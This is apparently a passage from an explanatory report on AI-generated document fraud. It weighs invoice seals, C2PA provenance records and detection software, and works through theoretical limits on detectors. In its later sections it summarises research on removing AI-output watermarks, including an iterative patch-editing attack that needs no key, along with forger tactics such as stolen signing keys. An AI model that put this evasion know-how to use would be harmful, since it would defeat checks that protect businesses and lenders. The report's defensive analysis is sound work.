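A seal doesn't help a company that never checks it. Nobody seems to publish figures on how often companies verify PDF seals or scan the codes on receipts, or on how many expense and accounts-payable programs do so automatically. Indirect evidence suggests that these checks are uncommon.

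The European Commission's evaluation divides the handling of an emailed invoice into receiving it, checking its data and entering them in the accounts. It lists no separate step for verifying a signature. Companies that receive many invoices use software to read the text from the page, and it will extract a criminal's account number as accurately as the supplier's. The evaluation also found that very small firms tend to exchange PDFs while knowing little about the rules on authenticity.

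Checkers of other documents behave similarly. Some readers of the French proof-of-address code don't check the signature, and Deutsche Bahn makes nearly all the queries to the blocking list for German travel passes.

Most people also see no sign of a C2PA record unless they install a browser extension or use one of the few websites that display an icon for it, according to IPTC. LinkedIn shows the icon but removes the record from the picture it displays, so a lender who downloads a photograph of pallets from the site can't check it with other software.

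An accounts department can test its system in a few minutes by changing one digit in a sealed PDF and submitting it. If the invoice reaches approval without a warning, the seals protect the company only when a clerk happens to open the file in a viewer that checks them.

Suppliers gain little by adding seals to invoices because no software checks them, and software companies have little reason to start checking while so few invoices carry seals. In the Commission's evaluation, more than half of the businesses consulted named their trading partners' lack of interest as an obstacle to electronic invoicing, and only about a third named unfamiliarity with the technology.

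### When a missing credential counts against the holder

Some people have good reasons not to want a signal on everything they send. Kaye and Dixon (2025) point out in *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a report for the research group World Privacy Forum, that C2PA records can include a precise location and details about the creator. Some creators need to stay anonymous, though others want their names attached to their work. Kaye and Dixon also warn that a missing record can itself lower trust in a file.

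C2PA responds that creators should be able to choose whether to take part, and its specification lets them remove some sensitive details. Kaye and Dixon object that products may not follow this guidance and that some details can't be removed. In its own study of possible harms, C2PA acknowledges that removed information may sometimes remain accessible, that its tools "may result in human rights violations", and that governments could misuse them.

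IPTC says software support for removing details from the record is still patchy, and it advises publishers to strip the whole record and add a new one containing only what they are willing to vouch for. A photographer can then prove who she is to a newspaper, which signs the picture without naming her. This is sensible for people who have a newspaper to sign for them, but a tenant who photographs damp walls for a dispute with her landlord usually has nobody to do so.

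IPTC also openly hopes for what Kaye and Dixon fear, a future in which "the absence of C2PA metadata will be signal enough" to suggest that content might not be trustworthy. Choosing not to take part would then carry a penalty.

That penalty is hard to separate from the benefit. Suppose a company receives 10,000 invoices, of which 100 are forged, and no forgery carries a valid seal. If 5% of the genuine invoices have a seal, 9,505 invoices arrive without one and about 1% of those are forged, so the clerk learns almost nothing from a missing seal. If 95% have a seal, 595 invoices arrive without one and about one in six of those is forged. A missing seal is now a useful warning, but 495 of the invoices without one are genuine, probably mostly from small or foreign suppliers.

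The privacy objection is weak for invoices, since a supplier has to put its name on them anyway. It is stronger for supporting photographs, which may show where somebody lives, and for proof of identity, since a person may lack a credential because they have no smartphone. A checker can reduce the harm by investigating further when a signal is missing, for example by phoning the supplier, and by never rejecting a document for that reason alone.

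### Who bears the loss

If a factory pays a forged invoice into the wrong account, it usually still owes the supplier, but courts sometimes divide the loss. In 2018 an American appeals court heard a case in which a car dealer had wired about $736,000 for 20 vehicles to a hacker. The hacker had sent the payment instructions from the seller's own email account. The court sent the case back so the judge could weigh how much each side's carelessness had contributed to the loss. Under a rule like this, a seller that seals its invoices can show that it took care, and a buyer that ignored a missing seal would look careless. Where the buyer bears the whole loss, sealing invoices doesn't give the seller this benefit.

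Sealing can also create a legal risk for the issuer. If a thief uses the supplier's key to put a qualified seal on an invoice with a new bank account, the legal presumption in favour of such seals means the supplier has to prove it did not issue the invoice.

The company that sold the certificate is liable under EU law for damage it causes by negligence, and the law presumes negligence if the company is a qualified provider. This helps a factory that paid an impostor who had obtained a certificate in the supplier's name. It doesn't help if the real supplier seals an invoice for valves it never sent, because the certificate correctly identified the supplier. The factory or lender then has to recover the money from the supplier, which may be bankrupt.

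Shared systems do not always fill these gaps. The German railways' fare association had no enforceable way to act against the bus company whose key was used to sign false passes, and First Brands' financing platform did not verify invoices.

Under EU payment law, a bank must refund a customer whose money goes to the wrong account because the bank failed to carry out the payee check properly. If the bank gave a warning and the customer paid anyway, it generally owes nothing. Banks therefore have a strong reason to run the check and display the result, but less reason to make sure that customers act on it.

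Britain goes further and has required banks since October 2024 to reimburse most victims of such fraud up to £85,000 per claim, unless the customer was grossly negligent. The rule covers individuals, very small businesses and small charities, so it would not cover the factory. It gives issuers no new reason to sign invoices, because the cost falls on the banks. The sending and receiving banks each pay half, so a bank that lets a fraudster open an account with a forged identity card now shares the cost.

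## Will provenance or detection hold up longer?

A company planning its defences for the next ten years can buy detection software, press its suppliers to sign their invoices, or do both. Signatures should hold up longer wherever issuers use them, because better image generators weaken detectors but not signatures. But many documents will never be signed, and a detector's alarms become more reliable as the number of unsigned documents shrinks.

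### The case for each

Making a forgery look more realistic doesn't help a forger compute the supplier's digital signature. Advances in mathematics can weaken a signature scheme, as the attack on HAWK showed, but an issuer can sign new documents with a stronger one. A company that relies on a detector may learn that a new generator defeats it only after it has paid out on forged documents.

The main advantage of detection is that it doesn't require the issuer to do anything. An employer can run detection software on a receipt from a restaurant that has never digitally signed anything, a payslip printed in 2019 or a scan from a supplier abroad. A new signing scheme doesn't cover documents already in circulation unless their issuers go back and sign them.

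In a Microsoft report that mostly favours signed records, Young and colleagues recommend detectors as a complement. They see detectors as a last resort when a file has lost its marks, and as the main defence against people who run open models that add no marks. They also speculate that Microsoft's own detectors could be right about 95% of the time on pictures that come from known generators and haven't been altered to evade detection.

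That guess looks too optimistic for documents. The best existing detector in the AIGDoc test averaged 70.2%, and Young and colleagues note that pictures altered in one spot are harder to detect, which is the case for an invoice with a changed amount. In research that the report cites, some detectors caught fewer than 30% of fakes under deliberate attack. Microsoft cut the success rate of one kind of attack from 41% to 2% by training its detector on attacked images, but according to the report, this will probably stop only less sophisticated attackers. The report also notes that the better a detector gets, the more people trust the fakes it misses.

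Richard Atkinson, who heads fraud and identity work in Australia and New Zealand for the credit-data company Experian, appears gloomier. In *Experian’s fraud chief says AI documents ‘near impossible’ to detect* (Tchetchenian, 2026), he says the quality of AI-made payslips and bank statements jumped when Google released Nano Banana Pro in November 2025. He describes finding these documents through manual review as "nearing on impossible", a narrower claim than the headline's. His claim fits the small study in which loan reviewers cleared the file in 115 of 132 judgements. It is weak evidence about detection software, and Experian sells fraud checks that compete with manual review.

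The day before, Australia's financial crime agency, AUSTRAC, had announced that an analysis of data from ten major banks had uncovered suspected mortgage fraud potentially worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Such an analysis can find a pattern across loans even when each payslip looks convincing.

### A ceiling on every detector

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) proves a limit on how well any detector can perform. The limit depends on total variation (TV), the largest gap between the share of fakes and the share of genuine items that have any given feature or combination of features. If 55% of AI-made lunch receipts have a slightly crooked price column, 45% of genuine ones do too, and nothing else separates them, TV is 0.1. It would be 0 if the two kinds were statistically identical and 1 if some feature or combination of features separated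 them perfectly.

The theorem concerns a detector's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine item:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

With a TV of 0.1, the limit is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, barely better than the 0.5 from guessing. A related limit, which is easier to apply, is that the share of fakes caught can't exceed the false-positive rate plus TV. At a TV of 0.1, a detector that wrongly flags 5% of genuine receipts can catch at most 15% of the fakes. To catch 90% while flagging only 1% of genuine receipts, TV must be at least 0.89.

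Although the paper is about text, the theorem holds for any two kinds of item, including photographs of receipts. It doesn't determine how large TV is, and the pessimistic forecast also assumes that better generators reduce it. Sadasivan and colleagues tested this assumption on a small scale. Larger neural networks imitated an artificial language more closely than smaller ones, and larger versions of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, came closer to ordinary web text. The researchers concede that nobody can measure TV precisely for real writing.

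Test results can set a minimum for TV. If a detector has accuracy a on a test that is half fake and half genuine, TV on that test is at least 2a − 1. PROBE, the best existing detector on AIGDoc, classified 99.5% of the images in the Seedream 4.5 group correctly, so TV there was at least about 0.99. For GPT-Image-2, eight of the nine existing detectors scored close to 50%, but the model trained on documents scored 83.9%. TV was therefore at least about 0.68, and the eight detectors had missed differences between the fake and genuine images.

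Even the born-digital pages edited with Nano-Banana-2 contained some evidence of editing. One detector was right on only 18% of that group, so reversing its answers would have been right on 82%. Some of this evidence may be a difference in file format or compression, which a clerk can't rely on in the files she receives.

The ceiling matters more when a forger edits the text inside a digital file. If a criminal replaces the account number in the supplier's PDF and saves it cleanly, the result can look exactly like an honest invoice from a supplier with that account. TV is then close to zero, and a checker can find the change only by comparing the invoice with another record.

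### Why many samples don't rescue one receipt

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, reply that a detector can examine many items from the same source, such as hundreds of posts from one social media account. Small differences then add up, and the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text approaches 1 for the whole collection. The number of posts needed grows with 1/TV², where TV is the distance for a single post, so halving that distance quadruples the number.

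The crooked price column shows what this means for receipts. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, gives the lowest possible average error as half of 1 − TV when fakes and genuine items are equally common. For one receipt with a TV of 0.1, that is 45%. Now suppose an employee's receipts are either all fake or all genuine, and the checker decides by counting crooked columns:

| Receipts from one employee | Lowest possible error |
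|---|---|
| 1 | 45% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 45 | about 25% |
| about 270 | 5% |

The offenders in AppZen's data averaged two fakes each, though one submitted 45. A second receipt doesn't improve detection, because conflicting results from the two receipts cancel out. Employees also mix fakes with genuine receipts, which dilutes the evidence further. A long text can provide many samples, but a receipt has few words, and the purchase determines most of them.

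Schnell suggests getting better evidence instead of a more confident classifier. A teacher who doubts an essay can question the student, and an accounts clerk can ask for the card payment record. A signature also adds evidence that the page lacks. If 90% of genuine invoices carry a seal and no forgery does, the total variation distance (TV) between genuine and forged invoices is at least 0.9 even when the pages look identical, and the ceiling on a detector's AUROC rises to 0.995.

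### Can a watermark be impossible to remove?

AI generators can also add a provenance signal to their output in the form of a watermark. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) calls a watermark strong if an attacker with limited computing power cannot erase it without clearly spoiling the output. The paper proves that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions. The first is that the attacker can judge whether an altered version is still good enough. The second is that the attacker can make small random changes that often preserve quality and that, repeated for a practical number of steps, can lead from one good version to almost any other.

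Under these assumptions, a forger can attack a marked picture of a lunch receipt by repeatedly altering a small patch and undoing any change that makes the receipt look wrong. After enough rounds, the picture is close to a random choice from all the good pictures of that receipt. A watermark detector that rarely flags unmarked pictures can flag only a small fraction of these, so it very probably won't flag the final picture. The forger needs neither the secret key nor any knowledge of how the watermark works.

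Zhang and colleagues accept that some outputs, such as the answer to an equation in a fixed format, leave no room for changes, but a generator can't watermark those either. They also accept that weak watermarks, which resist only specified changes such as light editing, remain useful against people who don't try hard to remove them.

*Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) tested both assumptions on text, and neither held up well. After up to 1,000 edits, language models could still tell in every test which of two original texts the result came from, so the edits had not moved the text far enough from its source. The best automated judge of quality had an F1 score of only 77% against human judgments. The attacks removed the watermark 26% of the time, but only about 10% of the time when counting just the texts that people judged to be as good as the original.

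That 10% success rate is less reassuring for documents than it sounds, because a forger with a public detector can test each attempt, look at the result himself and try again. If the attempts were independent, ten would give him a 65% chance of at least one success. The study also used models from 2024 and early 2025, ten volunteer reviewers and three watermarks, and it warns that better automated judges could make the attack practical.

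Lee and Chang (2026), in *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access*, proved a limit on how well attackers can remove their image watermark. The watermark is in the random numbers from which a generator starts a picture, and a detector can approximately recover these from the finished image. Lee and Chang showed that attackers who query the detector many times could work out the fixed secret behind an earlier scheme and so break it permanently. Their own scheme adds a fresh secret to every picture, and no efficient attacker can do meaningfully better against it than someone adding random noise about 1.41 times as strong as the attacker's changes.

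The two theorems are compatible because Zhang and colleagues allow any change that preserves quality, whereas Lee and Chang limit the size of the change. Lee and Chang's watermark is therefore weak by Zhang and colleagues' definition. Lee and Chang's proof also assumes that the attacker chooses all the queries in advance, so it doesn't cover a forger who uploads a receipt, sees the answer and adjusts the picture.

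It also matters whether the generator adds the mark while making an image or afterwards. Nemecek and colleagues cite a proof that generative AI can remove a broad class of invisible image watermarks, a result that Zhang and colleagues describe as covering marks added to finished pictures. They place Google's SynthID for images in that group. *WARP* (2026), which tested watermarks against 34 attacks, found that marks built in during generation survived much better when an image was rewritten.

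All this concerns removing a mark, which helps a forger when the mark shows that a picture is fake. Removing the seal from a supplier's invoice doesn't help, because the seal shows that the document is genuine. The forger is left with an unsigned invoice, and how suspicious that looks depends on how many honest suppliers sign theirs.

### What happens to detection as signing spreads

A batch of 10,000 invoices again contains 100 forgeries, none of them signed. A clerk accepts every invoice with a valid signature from a known supplier and runs a detector on the rest. The detector catches 59% of forgeries and flags 5% of genuine invoices, as in the AIGDoc pilot, and each flagged invoice costs seven euros of the clerk's time.

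| Genuine invoices signed | Unsigned invoices | Forged share of these | Alarms | Correct alarms | Cost per forgery found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10,000 | 1% | 554 | 11% | €66 |
| 50% | 5,050 | 2% | 307 | 19% | €36 |
| 90% | 1,090 | 9% | 109 | 54% | €13 |
| 99% | 199 | 50% | 64 | 92% | €8 |

The detector is the same in every row. Its alarms become more reliable because signatures have removed most of the honest documents it could wrongly flag. The same effect appears with Schnell's hypothetical essay detector, where the share of alarms that are correct rises from 16% to 95% when the share of AI essays rises from 1% to half. Wider signing therefore makes detection more useful, though most of the improvement comes late. Signing the first half of the honest documents raises the share of correct alarms only from 11% to 19%.

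The detector still misses 41 forgeries in every row. When 99% of genuine invoices are signed, 135 unsigned invoices raise no alarm, and about 30% of those are forged. The clerk would do better to phone about all 199 unsigned invoices, which would cost 1,393 euros. Compared with using the detector, each extra forgery found costs about 23 euros, which is worthwhile even for lunch receipts. When 90% are signed, phoning about every unsigned invoice costs about 168 euros per extra forgery, which makes sense for a 12,400-euro invoice but not for a lunch receipt. Detection software is most valuable when there are too many unsigned documents to check by hand and enough forgeries among them to make its alarms worth checking.

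These calculations also assume that the detector wrongly flags genuine invoices that remain unsigned no more often than others. But those invoices would come disproportionately from tiny firms, foreign suppliers and people who send scans, and the detector may wrongly flag them more often. Schnell describes a 2023 experiment in which seven AI-text detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of essays by non-native English speakers. If the invoice detector flagged 20% of the genuine unsigned invoices instead of 5%, only 23% of its alarms would be correct at 90% coverage, and 75% at 99%.

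### Where forgers go next

As missing signatures become suspicious, the easiest way around them for forgers is to pose as an issuer nobody expects to sign, such as a foreign supplier, a very small firm or a restaurant. Detection would still help there. If every domestic supplier signed and 5% of genuine invoices came from exempt firms abroad, 70% of the detector's alarms would be correct. The rest would be false alarms on honest foreign suppliers, who would face extra questions.

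Forgers can also get a genuine issuer to state something false, as with the shell companies that already sell sham invoices. A bribed clerk or a stolen login can produce the same result, as with the pharmacists' accounts used to create false French health passes. The document then comes from the issuer's own system, so its page and signature are exactly like those of an honest document. The total variation distance (TV) between the two is zero, which limits a detector's AUROC to 0.5, no better than a coin toss. Only evidence about the event itself, such as whether a delivery took place, can expose the false statement.

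A stolen key allows forgery on a larger scale, as happened with German travel passes signed with a bus company's key. Young and colleagues describe an attacker who takes a screenshot of an AI-made picture and uses a stolen certificate to sign the new file as a camera original. A careful validator rejects the file only if somebody has noticed and reported the theft. They add that a forger may not need to steal the key. Special hardware can stop anyone from copying a key off an ordinary office computer, but it does much less to stop malicious software on that computer from using the key. Phones are better protected, and signing on a well-run server is safer still.

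In their warning about C2PA, Golaszewski and colleagues call the underlying cryptography "battle tested" and blame the way C2PA integrates it, including the optional revocation check. Engineers can correct such faults, but they cannot remove the limit on how well detectors can perform. The warning is therefore a reason not to rely on C2PA now, but it doesn't count against signatures in the long run. But stolen keys become more valuable as more checkers trust signatures, and the damage depends on how quickly checking software is updated after a theft. The critics also want C2PA linked to services that lead users to a file's original source, which would work like an issuer lookup.

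The invoice example allows a rough comparison of signing and detection. The detector alone misses 41 of the 100 forgeries. If 99% of genuine invoices are signed, and the clerk phones about every unsigned invoice but pays every signed one, she loses money only on forgeries with a valid signature. She would pay more forgeries than with the detector alone if more than 41 of the 100 had one. Running the detector on the signed invoices as well would add about 490 false alarms.

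Signatures should continue to work much better than detection for receipts, if restaurants ever adopt them, because few people who fake a lunch receipt will steal a restaurant's signing key. Their advantage is smaller for invoices, because a shell company can sign a fraudulent invoice in its own name, and the buyer can block it only by keeping a list of suppliers it has already vetted.
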